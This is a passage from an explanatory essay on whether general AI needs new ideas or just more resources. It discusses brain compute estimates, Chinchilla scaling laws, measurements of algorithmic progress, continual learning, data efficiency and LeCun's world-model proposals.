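But the size of that network depends on its design as well as on the neuron's complexity. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) designed a model with slowly fading memories, more like a real cell's, and matched the same simulated neuron with about 8,000 parameters instead of 10 million. They did this partly by using the known layout of the neuron's branches. If the model uses each parameter once per millisecond, for one multiplication and one addition, simulating a neuron takes 1.6 × 10^7 operations per second and simulating the whole brain takes 1.6 × 10^18.

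| Method of counting | Operations per second | B200 chips at peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 operation per impulse at a synapse | 10^13 to 10^15 | less than 1 |
| 100 operations per impulse at a synapse | 10^15 to 10^17 | 1 to 23 |
| An 8,000-parameter model of each neuron | 1.6 × 10^18 | about 360 |
| A seven-layer network for each neuron | 2 × 10^21 | about 440,000 |

Even the third row is probably too high. About four-fifths of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most are tiny cells with around four inputs each, while the simulated cell had 1,278. If only the 16 billion neurons of the cortex need the 8,000-parameter model, the total falls to about 2.6 × 10^17. On the other hand, *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that human neurons are harder to imitate than rat ones. All these studies also imitated simulated cells,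 which may not do everything real ones do.

It therefore seems reasonable to raise the top of Carlsmith's range by a factor of perhaps ten, to 10^18, but not by 20,000. The brain may not need such exact timing, and a system that is hard to predict isn't necessarily a powerful computer. Carlsmith's example is a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to forecast. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed the better test of training a living neuron to do something useful that normally takes a deep network, such as recognising handwritten digits.

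Artificial networks might still benefit from more complicated units. In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) varied both the number of units in a network and the complexity of each unit. With a fixed number of parameters, networks of moderately complex units predicted Wikipedia text better than networks of very simple or very complex ones. With four times as many parameters, the best design went from 512 units with 15 memory cells each to 1,024 units with 25 each. The networks were small, and moderately complex units look more like a way to use parameters efficiently than a requirement for general intelligence.

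### What sufficient computing power shows

Running a finished mind takes much less computation than training one. At the central estimate of 10^15 operations per second, a brain performs about 10^24 operations in its first 32 years, or 10^26 at the top of Carlsmith's original range. The largest training run listed by the research group Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26, which is 500 times the central estimate. Epoch AI also found that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so if the trend has continued, the largest run at the end of 2026 would be about ten times as large.

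Goertzel's claim that computers were too weak was therefore reasonable in 2012 but is much harder to defend now. Titan, the world's fastest supercomputer at the end of that year, performed about 1.8 × 10^16 operations per second and would have needed almost two years to perform 10^24 operations. A cluster of 100,000 B200 chips running at 40% of its peak speed would take about an hour and a half.

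This is a problem for the incremental view. If a child's brain reaches general intelligence with 10^24 operations, and models trained with hundreds of times as many still fall short, the brain presumably learns in a better way, and that could be the missing method. An incrementalist can reply that evolution had already done much of the necessary computation. Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 forecast drew on Carlsmith's research, estimated that all nervous systems over the course of evolution performed about 10^41 operations. Evolution could pass on only what fits in a genome of 775 megabytes, but finding the right genome may have taken a great deal of computation. A less efficient method might also be good enough, just as airliners fly despite being less energy-efficient than albatrosses.

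Having enough computing power doesn't rule out the need for a new idea, either. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Even with a seven-layer network for every neuron, simulating them would take only about 6 × 10^12 operations per second, a tiny fraction of what one B200 can do. Yet Carlsmith reported in 2020 that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. The main obstacle was researchers' limited knowledge of what the worm's neurons do, not a lack of computing power.

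AI models are also still smaller than the brain. The largest models whose size is public have between one and a few trillion parameters, while the brain has at least 100 trillion synapses. A parameter and a synapse aren't equivalent, but an incrementalist can fairly say that nobody has yet tried present methods at the scale of a brain. If developers build models that large and the same weaknesses remain, incrementalists will no longer be able to attribute them to insufficient size.

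## Whether progress has come from ideas or from resources

The belief that larger models will keep getting better comes mostly from experience. Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argued in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that can use more computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge by a wide margin. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power will stay the same, so they build in what they know about a problem. This helps quickly, but the gains level off while computers keep getting cheaper.

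One of his cases is speech recognition. In the 1970s the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored a competition in which many entrants built knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract into their systems. Others used hidden Markov models. These treat speech as a chain of unseen states, each of which makes some sounds more likely, and they get their probabilities from recordings. The statistical systems did much more computation and won. Neural networks, which have even less knowledge of speech built in, later replaced them.

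Go followed the same pattern. Programmers spent decades encoding expert knowledge so that their programs would need less search. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by combining large-scale search with networks trained on human games and on games against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games and won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee.

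The bitter lesson counts against insights about what minds contain more than insights about how minds discover things. Sutton thinks the contents of minds, such as our ideas about space and objects, are too complicated for anyone to write down, so developers should build in only the methods that can find them. "We want AI agents that can discover like we can," he writes. Deutsch could agree with this, since he thinks the missing theory is about how minds create explanations.

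General methods are also ideas. Genewein and colleagues point out that brute-force search fails on almost everything except toy problems, and that even in chess the gains came from searching better. With 35 legal moves in each position, looking eight moves ahead means examining about 2 trillion positions. Alpha-beta pruning, which dates from the early decades of AI, skips moves a sensible opponent would never allow. In the best case, this reduces the number of positions to about 3 million. Deep Blue combined alpha-beta pruning with a great deal of fast hardware.

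Sutton does not think his lesson favours language models in particular. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that these models depend heavily on human knowledge, and that he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

### What ten times the compute buys

Scaling laws make the case for more computation precise. The best-known one comes from Jordan Hoffmann and his colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

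L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

*L* is the model's average prediction error per token, *N* is its number of parameters, and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. *E* is the error that would remain however large the model and its data became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra error from having a finite model, and the third is the extra error from having finite data. Researchers choose the constants *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* to fit the results of many training runs. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations.

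Hoffmann's team trained more than 400 models, fitted the formula to the results, and then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the fit. They recovered about 240 of the results from the colours of the dots in a published chart and got noticeably different constants. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the constants differed because their own fitting program had stopped too early.

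Suppose a developer has ten times Chinchilla's training compute and divides it equally, so that the parameters and the data each grow by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The two sets of constants then give these results:

| | 2022 constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| *A* and *a* | 406.4 and 0.339 | 482.0 and 0.348 |
| *B* and *b* | 410.7 and 0.285 | 2,085 and 0.366 |
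| Error at Chinchilla's size | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| Error with ten times the compute | 1.854 | 1.921 |

With the corrected constants, ten times the compute lowers the error by 0.053. The model's typical probability for the correct token rises from 13.9% to 14.6%, and no amount of compute could raise it above 16.2%. This small reduction in error is a third of all the error that a developer could remove.

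The correction also changes how much training data developers are advised to use. The 2022 constants imply that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, which is what Chinchilla used. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms that the original advice to enlarge the model and the data together holds up well. The formula is less reliable for predicting a model's error. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), its forecasts get worse the further they go beyond the runs used to fit it.

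Even with an accurate forecast of the error, we couldn't predict what a model will be able to do, because the error is an average over all tokens and most tokens are routine. Suppose one token in a thousand is the crucial step in an argument, and a model's probability for it rises from 50% to 99%. The model's reasoning would improve greatly, but its average error would fall by only 0.0007, about an eightieth of the reduction from the tenfold increase in compute. The error could also fall substantially without any improvement in reasoning.

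Steady progress can also look sudden. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the task 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task 82% of the time. Sarma and colleagues cite researchers who argue that many abilities that seemed to appear abruptly in larger models improve smoothly when measured with a more gradual score. Smooth improvement makes the effects of scaling more predictable, but only for abilities that people already know how to measure.

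### Measuring ideas in units of compute

An idea that makes training more efficient has much the same effect as buying more chips, so researchers often measure ideas by how much compute they save. A new method that matches the old level of performance with half the training compute counts as a twofold gain. Algorithmic progress is the accumulation of such gains.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated it from the test results of more than 200 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a scaling law in which newer models count as larger than they really are:

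N_eff = N × e^(g × (Y − Y₀))

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" (Ho et al., 2024) modelled better methods as increasing a model's effective size and effective training data exponentially with the year it appeared. It estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. It still attributed more of the overall improvement to additional compute than to better methods.

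Anson Ho has since become one of the estimate's more effective critics. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he admits that it falsely assumes every developer has equally good methods at any given time, and says the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. His best guess for all kinds of training is now a tenfold gain each year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. The estimate's agreement with others adds little support. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that imply halving times of six to eight months, but argues that they measure different things. One of them concerns the cost of running a finished model, not of training it.

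In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) say the 2024 estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over the period. To look for that gain, they removed one improvement at a time from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The separate gains, including the gain from replacing an older kind of network with the transformer, multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but the changes together gave a factor of only 7.9.

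The team then compared the transformer at different scales with the LSTM, a leading design for language before 2017 that reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower level. Gundlach and colleagues extended both curves to the largest training budgets they considered for 2023, and estimate that switching to the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. Balancing model size against data as Hoffmann's team recommended reduced it by another factor of 3.7, and everything else by a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360, and the two largest changes account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale.

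These results make it hard to separate ideas from resources. The comparisons that gave 8 and 29 used the same two architectures, the transformer and the LSTM, and differed only in scale. Developers would have gained rather little from the transformer if they had kept their training runs small, and they would have needed hundreds of times more compute to get as far with the LSTM. Most of the gain required both the transformer and larger training runs, and there is no correct way to divide it between them.

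The measured rate of progress depends on the model used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine developers who train the same improved transformer every year with more and more compute. Its efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two. Measured algorithmic progress could therefore be rapid in years when nobody had a new idea.

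The 352 figure is uncertain, since it comes from extrapolating the LSTM results by a factor of roughly 100,000 in compute, and a better-tuned LSTM might have kept up for longer. Genewein and colleagues, who credit many small changes, could still be right about image recognition or improvements that nobody has published. But for the basic training of language models, the experiments suggest that a couple of large changes produced most of the improvement, which supports the moderate claim more than the incremental view.

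Better data may have mattered just as much. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han trained small models with every combination of methods and public data from 2019 to 2025. On a set of fairly easy questions, switching to newer data was equivalent to multiplying compute by 12.0, while switching to newer methods was equivalent to multiplying it by only 3.7. They warn that data quality probably matters less for large models, and that much research on methods went into making very large training runs possible, a benefit that a small experiment can't detect.

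Better data is hard to classify as either an idea or a resource. Training a second network to pick out useful web pages is an idea, while paying thousands of experts to write examples is closer to buying a resource. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* objects to the term "algorithmic progress" because it covers everything except compute, including both kinds of data improvement.

### Three past steps

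Backpropagation was a conceptual insight, though not one about intelligence. Measuring each parameter's effect on the error by changing it slightly and rerunning the network would take 175 billion runs for a single adjustment to a network the size of GPT-3. Backpropagation instead applies the chain rule of calculus, working backwards from the output, and calculates all 175 billion effects with about as much computation as three runs. The Finnish mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa published the general procedure in 1970, long before it became popular.

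The approach behind AlexNet then had to wait decades for faster hardware, more labelled data and better training methods. Training AlexNet took about 5 × 10^17 operations. The Cray Y-MP, one of the fastest computers of 1988, would have needed about six years to do that at its peak speed, and nobody had a million labelled pictures to train on. Ho and colleagues show the effect of training methods by citing a 2022 experiment in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a network that LeCun's team had used in 1989 to read handwritten digits. Karpathy kept the network's original size but updated the training methods, which reduced its errors by 60%.

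The transformer is harder to classify. Judged by its parts, it was an incremental improvement. Its main component, attention, lets a network draw directly on any part of a text. Researchers in Montreal added attention to an LSTM-like translation network in 2014. Three years later, the Google team's boldest step was to remove the LSTM-like part and keep the attention. The team was trying to improve machine translation and had no new theory of language or thought.

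Judged by its effects, the transformer was much more than an ordinary trick. Most of the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested save the same proportion of compute at every scale, while the transformer saves more as the scale grows. This suggests a more precise version of the moderate claim. A new method is as important as the transformer, rather than an ordinary trick, if its advantage keeps growing with compute or if it provides an ability that no amount of compute would have provided without it.

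Reinforcement learning for reasoning was mostly an incremental idea. Learning from reward was decades old, and researchers had known since about 2022 that models answer better when they write out their working. But this kind of training needs a model that is already fairly good, because it can only reinforce approaches that sometimes succeed. If a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, 64 attempts will almost certainly include a success. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, the chance of a success in 64 attempts is about 0.6%. Epoch AI therefore thinks that reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2. A researcher could have had the idea in 2019 and reasonably concluded that it didn't work.

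According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months its progress came entirely from reinforcement learning and other later stages of training. That counts against the simplest view of scaling, in which progress comes only from bigger base models. An incrementalist can reply that OpenAI was still adding compute, but in the later stages of training.

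These steps show that an idea can look unimportant until the resources to use it exist, though none of them came from a theory of what intelligence is.

### Whether the next method will arrive in time

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues that AGI could be close even if it needs another method as important as the transformer. He expects that method to add to existing ones, so that AGI would share most of its technical basis with language models. He reasons that the brain is a neural network, so AGI will very probably use neural networks, and probably deep learning. Even LeCun thinks that the first AGIs may come from deep learning, though not from language models.

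To estimate the wait for the next breakthrough, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for *T* years will probably last about *T* more. In its usual form, the law puts the chance of no breakthrough in the next *t* years at T/(T + t), the same formula Sevilla and Erdil use for a record of failure. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so by this rule there is a 50% chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance is 50% within 16 years and 25% within about five. He thinks the real wait will be shorter, because there are far more AI researchers than there used to be and AI is beginning to help them.

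He doesn't expect a long delay after the discovery either. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time building up to larger training runs. Now that they have the chips, they could train a new kind of model at full scale almost at once.

The estimate depends on which advances count as breakthroughs. Alexander's list has nothing between the multi-layer network of 1967 and deep learning in 2010. Someone applying the rule in 1976 would have expected the next advance by about 1985, 25 years too early. If backpropagation counts, the forecast was off by only a year. The rule also gives the chance of *some* major advance, rather than the chance of finding what AGI needs. AGI might need two or three new methods, or the next major advance might only make models cheaper to train.

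Alexander also argues, as mentioned at the start, that laboratories would get past a stall within a few months by trying proposals they already have. Gundlach and colleagues provide the best reply, though they weren't writing about his essay. A method whose advantage grows with scale may look modest in a small test, and some methods might even do worse than existing ones until the training run is very large. The laboratories would then have to test many proposals at great expense, which might take more than a few months. Epoch AI also reports the opposite problem, citing an OpenAI researcher who says that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale.

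A method could look useless until it is tried at very large scale, and reasoning training was somewhat like this, but we don't know how common such methods are. The transformer's advantage was already visible in small experiments, where it beat the LSTM by a factor of about eight. Large laboratories can also run more big tests now than anyone could in 2017.

Extending the present trend also works only if a new method starts wherever language models stop and improves at the same rate, as Alexander expects. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip, is a good precedent, since engineers kept it going for decades through many changes of technique. But Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping it going takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. A new method may also lag well behind the old one at first, as neural networks did for most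 of the 1990s. And if present models hardly have the missing ability, we can't forecast when it will arrive from the trend in what they already do well.

### Evolutions and paradigm shifts

Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, report a fairly broad consensus that the present approach is not enough for human-level AGI, even with tools and extra computation when a model answers. They list several missing ingredients, including a much longer working memory, continual learning, and reliable decision-making in interactive settings, and expect AGI to need at least some of them.

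They call these additions "evolutions" of the present paradigm, although their position sounds like the moderate claim. They reserve "paradigm shift" for more drastic changes, such as a completely new architecture or a new way of adjusting a network's parameters. Their examples include brain-like chips and training by reinforcement from the start. They think such shifts will probably come only when the evolutions reach a ceiling, and are almost impossible to forecast.

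Their definition of an evolution is rather odd, because it depends on whether many researchers are already working on the problem with the most advanced models. By that standard, continual learning would count as an evolution even if the solution were as original as backpropagation. The number of researchers working on a problem is some evidence of how soon it may be solved, but very little evidence of how new the solution will be.

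Some of the faults Genewein and colleagues discuss might require a break with present methods, especially those that come from learning from a fixed collection of data. For example, models produce confident falsehoods partly because the text they learn from has no labels showing how certain each fact is. A model trained on records of other people's decisions may also misjudge the effects of its own decisions, since the records leave out much of what caused people to act as they did. Newer models have improved somewhat on all of these faults without such a break, but Genewein and colleagues don't claim to know whether that will continue.

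## Abilities said to be missing from present models

The moderate missing-insight claim is easiest to judge when someone names the missing ability. The most popular candidate is continual learning, which Genewein and colleagues also list. Other critics think the gap is instead in how much data models need, how well they understand the physical world, or how they handle symbols and causes.

### Why models stop learning

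Richard Sutton finds it odd that learning that continues after training has a special term. "All learning is continual," he says in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, and he thinks nobody needed the extra word before the recent boom.

Developers could keep training a model while people use it, but new training tends to damage what the model learned earlier, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its two inputs by the weights *w₁* and *w₂* and adds the results. Both weights are 1, so it correctly gives 2 for the inputs (1, 1). Developers then train it to give 3 for (1, 0), using only that example. The second input is 0, so gradient descent changes only *w₁*, raising it to 3, and the network now gives 4 for (1, 1). Training on both examples together would have found the weights 3 and −1, which give the right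 answer for each.

Brains seem to avoid overwriting old memories with new ones by dividing the work. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the hippocampus stores new memories quickly, in groups of neurons that overlap little, while the neocortex changes its connections gradually. AI laboratories instead mix old and new data and release a new model every few months. This works for general knowledge but is far too slow and expensive for retaining what one model learns in one office on one day.

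### Byrnes's argument

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) that a model can't acquire continual learning by imitating people who have it. He asks readers to imagine a program that teaches itself the video game Breakout, adjusting its own parameters over a million rounds. A transformer trains on the whole process, learning to predict the program's next move. Its developers then freeze its parameters, as they do with language models.

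The frozen transformer may play as well as the program did at any stage covered by its training data, but Byrnes doesn't think it would keep improving as the program would have. An ideal imitator, such as Solomonoff's method, could discover the program's learning procedure and run it, but a transformer can only do what a network with fixed parameters can do. To keep up, it would have to reproduce in its activations what the program achieved by changing its parameters millions of times. The only practical way to find out where all those changes lead is to make them, and a system that does so is running a learning algorithm instead of imitating one.

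Byrnes says the argument doesn't show that language models are stupid or that they can't lead to superintelligence. His position is a version of the moderate claim, because he expects somebody to eventually invent real continual learning as ordinary code that updates parameters.

A transformer with unlimited written steps can simulate any computer (see the section on parallel processing), so a frozen network that is allowed to write could in principle simulate a learner. Byrnes accepts this but considers it irrelevant in practice, which is the most doubtful step in his argument. He imagines a model trained on text with all traces of linear algebra removed, whose users then give it the textbooks to read. Every sentence connects one unfamiliar concept to another, and because the model's parameters never change, it has to make sense of them all afresh for each token it writes. He argues that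 its own notes would be just as unintelligible to it as the textbooks, whereas a student would learn the subject in a few months because her brain changes as she reads.

One commenter on the post replied that a model could write explanations suited to its own early layers, and that reinforcement learning could teach it to do this well. Another trained a small network to imitate a standard strategy for choosing between slot machines, using runs of 50 steps, and found that it kept learning up to the 100th step. This is a counterexample, but a small one, because the strategy only requires keeping a count and an average for each machine. Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, which would be expensive but much more informative.

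Byrnes also suggests an easier test. Several papers describe networks that supposedly learned to learn by watching another program improve. He objects that the networks may just have copied the good strategies they saw towards the end. Researchers could cut off the recording while the other program is still mediocre, then check whether the network keeps improving past that point. If it did, that would seriously weaken his argument.

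### Notes, long context and new models

The main reply is that a system can learn even if the network inside it doesn't. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s Podcast With Richard Sutton* makes this point briefly, and *Prosaic Continual Learning* develops it in detail. When a model finishes a task, it writes a few short reminders that are included in every later session, and longer documentation that it can look up in those sessions. Coding agents already work roughly like this.

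In the essay's example, a model can take in a million tokens at once and needs half of that for its current task. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of reminders after each, it fills the other half in 50 days. By then its developers may have released a better model, which can use the notes and shorten them. Developers could also train models to write useful notes by rewarding a model when a later copy does well using those notes.

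*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this approach to building aeroplanes without flapping wings. Byrnes thinks it confuses information with understanding. He argues that no set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old expert, because the expert has spent 20 years changing her brain. *Prosaic Continual Learning* partly agrees, predicting that real gains in intelligence will come only from new models. The remaining disagreement is about how much of a job consists of facts that can be written down.

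Experiments from 2026 suggest that whether a model must change its parameters to learn from experience depends on the task. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with fixed parameters and an external memory solved 22 of 84 tasks that it had previously failed. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026), Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 109 tasks in four settings, including a code repository and a database. Letting the model see records of its past attempts raised its average success on new tasks from 28.8% to 49.4%. Adding reinforcement learning that changed the parameters raised it only to 51.6%. However, the model often skipped checks that the new task needed when it had the records, and the reinforcement learning helped to restore those checks.

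In *Continual-ARC*, Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) got nearly the opposite result with the same small model. In their puzzles, the solver has to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. Each of 25 rules came back eight times with a new grid, often after a long gap. The model could request worked examples, but each request and each wrong answer carried a penalty, so a model that had learned something would have a lower total penalty. Afterwards the researchers froze everything it had learned and tested it on the same 25 rules and on 100 new ones.

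| What the system kept | Saving on familiar rules | Saving on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Notes by Qwen3.5-9B | none measurable | none measurable |
| Notes by a stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash, for Qwen, with expert instructions for both | 34% | none measurable |
| Notes by GLM for its own use, with expert instructions | 74% | none measurable |
| Changes to Qwen's parameters, trained to imitate GLM | 57% | 29% |

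The two studies are compatible if notes help models retain facts much better than skills. A note about how a database is organised helps with the next question about that database. A program that solves one puzzle doesn't help with a different puzzle, even though the puzzles share many basic operations. This gives Byrnes some support, but not much, because most of the models were small and part of what Qwen learned was how to operate its harness.

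The bigger problem with the 29% is that Qwen had a better model to imitate, and that model had expert instructions. Lenton and colleagues also tried methods that don't require a better model, and those methods failed. The best model in the world would need a method of that kind, because it has no better model to imitate.

A convincing demonstration would have to separate learning from initial ability. Asawa (2026), in *Beyond Static Intelligence*, describes a benchmark that does this and checks whether the improvement lasts when the environment changes. A good practical test would be to leave a model in an unusual job for a year, then compare it with a fresh copy given only the first model's notes, and with a person who started the job on the same day as the first model. If the notes account for all the improvement and the model keeps up with the person, the gap was an engineering problem.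 *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) suggests that memory could be enough but reports that current agents can't reliably improve over long deployments. Memory probably will be enough for many office jobs. For the full range of human abilities, which includes mastering a subject nobody has written about, a way of updating parameters from limited experience looks necessary. Such a method would be comparable in scale to the transformer, because it would provide an ability that more compute alone does not.

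### Sutton's alternative

Sutton wants to start over with systems that learn from experience. Patel's September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, includes Patel's summary of Sutton's position, which is that language models can't learn on the job however large they become, and that a system able to do so would need no separate training phase. Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. According to Sequoia Capital, he thinks language models account for about a quarter of intelligence.

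His main reason is what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis. The world is so much more complicated than any machine or simulation that every model of it is an approximation, and the approximation has to change as the machine's circumstances do. The hypothesis is plausible, but it applies to people too, and we can't infer from it how often a machine must update its parameters. Updating them every few months might be enough for some purposes.

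*The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a NeurIPS talk by Sutton, describes the design in more detail. Every part of the system learns all the time, and each weight has its own learning speed, which the system also learns. The system builds abstract ideas in stages. A household robot might notice that open doors matter, practise opening them, learn to predict the results, and then use "open the door" as a single step in its plans.

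Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with ideas from an algorithm called continual backpropagation. The best published evidence for that algorithm concerns a different problem. In 2024 he and his colleagues showed that networks trained on a long series of tasks gradually lose the ability to learn new ones. On one series of picture-sorting tasks, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. Continual backpropagation prevents this by regularly resetting a few of the least-used units. It is less clear that this also stops a large network from forgetting what it has learned. Sutton and Javed are aiming for a trillion-parameter system that keeps learning on 20 watts, about what a brain uses. Anything close to that would be very strong evidence for their approach.

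### Learning from less data

People need far less language than models do. A child in a talkative household hears roughly 10 million words a year, or 200 million by the age of 20. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is 27 trillion words:

27,000,000,000,000 / 200,000,000 = 135,000

At the child's rate, hearing that much would take 2.7 million years. Someone who also reads for two hours a day for ten years, at 300 words a minute, adds about 130 million words, which lowers the ratio only to about 80,000.

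This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the model also learns over a hundred languages and far more facts than any person knows. Since 2023 the BabyLM competition has asked researchers to train models on at most 100 million words, about as many as a child has encountered by age 13. The best early entries did better on the organisers' language tests than some models trained on trillions of words. But those tests mainly covered grammar and basic comprehension, and no model trained on so little text can yet reason like a 13-year-old.

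In a November 2025 interview with Patel, recounted in 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), Ilya Sutskever said that models generalise far worse than people do, which he considers a basic fault. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and one who does well after 100. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he thinks today's models are like the first.

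One reply, as with computing power, is that the rest of the training happened through evolution. The genome is far too small to hold that much knowledge, but it could pass on a good initial brain structure and a good way of learning. Sutskever accepts this explanation for abilities such as seeing and walking, but points out that people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, and these skills are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. He concludes that people may just have a better learning algorithm.

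That seems right, but mathematics and programming languages are human inventions, so it isn't surprising that they suit human brains. Reading is just as recent, and it uses parts of the brain that recognise objects. An incrementalist can also argue that pretraining plays the role of evolution. It is wasteful, but developers do it once and copy the result as often as they like, and a trained model can often pick up a new format or rule from a few examples. On this view, the waste matters only where data is scarce, such as within a particular company, in a new science or during a robot's first week in an unfamiliar house. Continual learning matters in the same cases, so a single method might close both gaps.

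Engineering has made some progress in reducing the data models need. In 2025 a group at Stanford trained small models on 200 million tokens, less than a person hears by age 20. The group estimated that it could match its ordinary method with about a fifth of the data by going over the data many times, using larger models with stronger safeguards against memorising, and combining the predictions of several models. A fivefold saving is useful but small next to an 80,000-fold gap. A model trained from scratch on a few hundred million words, perhaps with a childhood's worth of video, would clearly close the gap if it could converse and reason as well as ordinary adults. If small savings together can't produce such a model, the most likely missing piece is a new learning rule.

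Sutskever hasn't said publicly what his would be. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reports that his company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $7 billion. In August 2026 机器之心 reported an investor's statement that the company's first model was due that month, and an unconfirmed rumour that a smaller laboratory had made a breakthrough in continual learning. Safe Superintelligence had not yet published any research that anyone could judge it by.

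### Models of the physical world

Yann LeCun argues that children learn from richer data than models do, not from less of it. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes per second. That makes about 115 terabytes, nearly as much as the text used to train Qwen3, which takes up about 144 terabytes. The weak point in this argument is that children born blind also grow up intelligent, and they learn about space and objects through senses that carry much less information.

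LeCun wants machines to learn how the world behaves from video, but not by predicting pixels. A language model can give a probability to each of the 50,000 or so possible next tokens, but a colour picture only 256 pixels square has about 10^473,000 possible versions, too many to list in the same way. Most of the detail in a video, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree, is impossible to predict and of no use. A network that has to guess it anyway tends to produce a blurred average.

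His proposal, which he set out in 2022, is the joint-embedding predictive architecture. An encoder *E* turns what a camera sees now, *x*, into a summary, and does the same for what it sees next, *y*. A predictor *P* then tries to get from the first summary to the second, given an action *a*. Training reduces the error

‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

The encoder can omit the leaves from its summary, so the predictor doesn't have to predict them. But if the encoder gave the same summary for every picture, the error would be zero and the network would have learned nothing, so much of the research has gone into preventing this. A robot can plan with the trained model by testing many sequences of actions in the predictor and choosing the one predicted to end closest to its goal. A language model that only predicts text has no such planning step, though reasoning models do something like it in words.

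Meta tested this design in V-JEPA 2, released in 2025 while LeCun was still there. Researchers trained it on over a million hours of video and then on only 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. It could then control an arm in a laboratory that wasn't in its training data, picking up unfamiliar objects and putting them down in the right place 65% to 80% of the time. That is impressive for so little robot data, but far below a child's skill. These models also have trouble when conditions change. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes a new method that LeCun helped develop, which lets such a model adjust while it plans, for instance when an object weighs less than expected. So LeCun's approach needs a form of continual learning too.

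In January 2022 LeCun said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Chatbots were soon answering such questions correctly, which shows that text contains more about the physical world than he expected. He can still fairly say that describing a push is different from carrying one out.

Learning to predict sequences can produce a model of the world, but good predictions don't guarantee that the model is sound. In 2022 researchers trained a small transformer only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They found a representation of the board inside it, and when they altered this representation, the transformer's choice of moves changed to match. In 2024 another group trained a transformer on taxi routes in Manhattan. It gave almost perfect directions, but the map implied by its answers contained streets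 that don't exist, and when the researchers closed 1% of the real streets, its accuracy fell to 67%.

Predicting pictures has also worked better than LeCun's argument suggests. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in 2025, generates scenes that a user can walk through and that stay consistent for a few minutes. That is a short time, however, and a scene can look realistic even if its physics is wrong.

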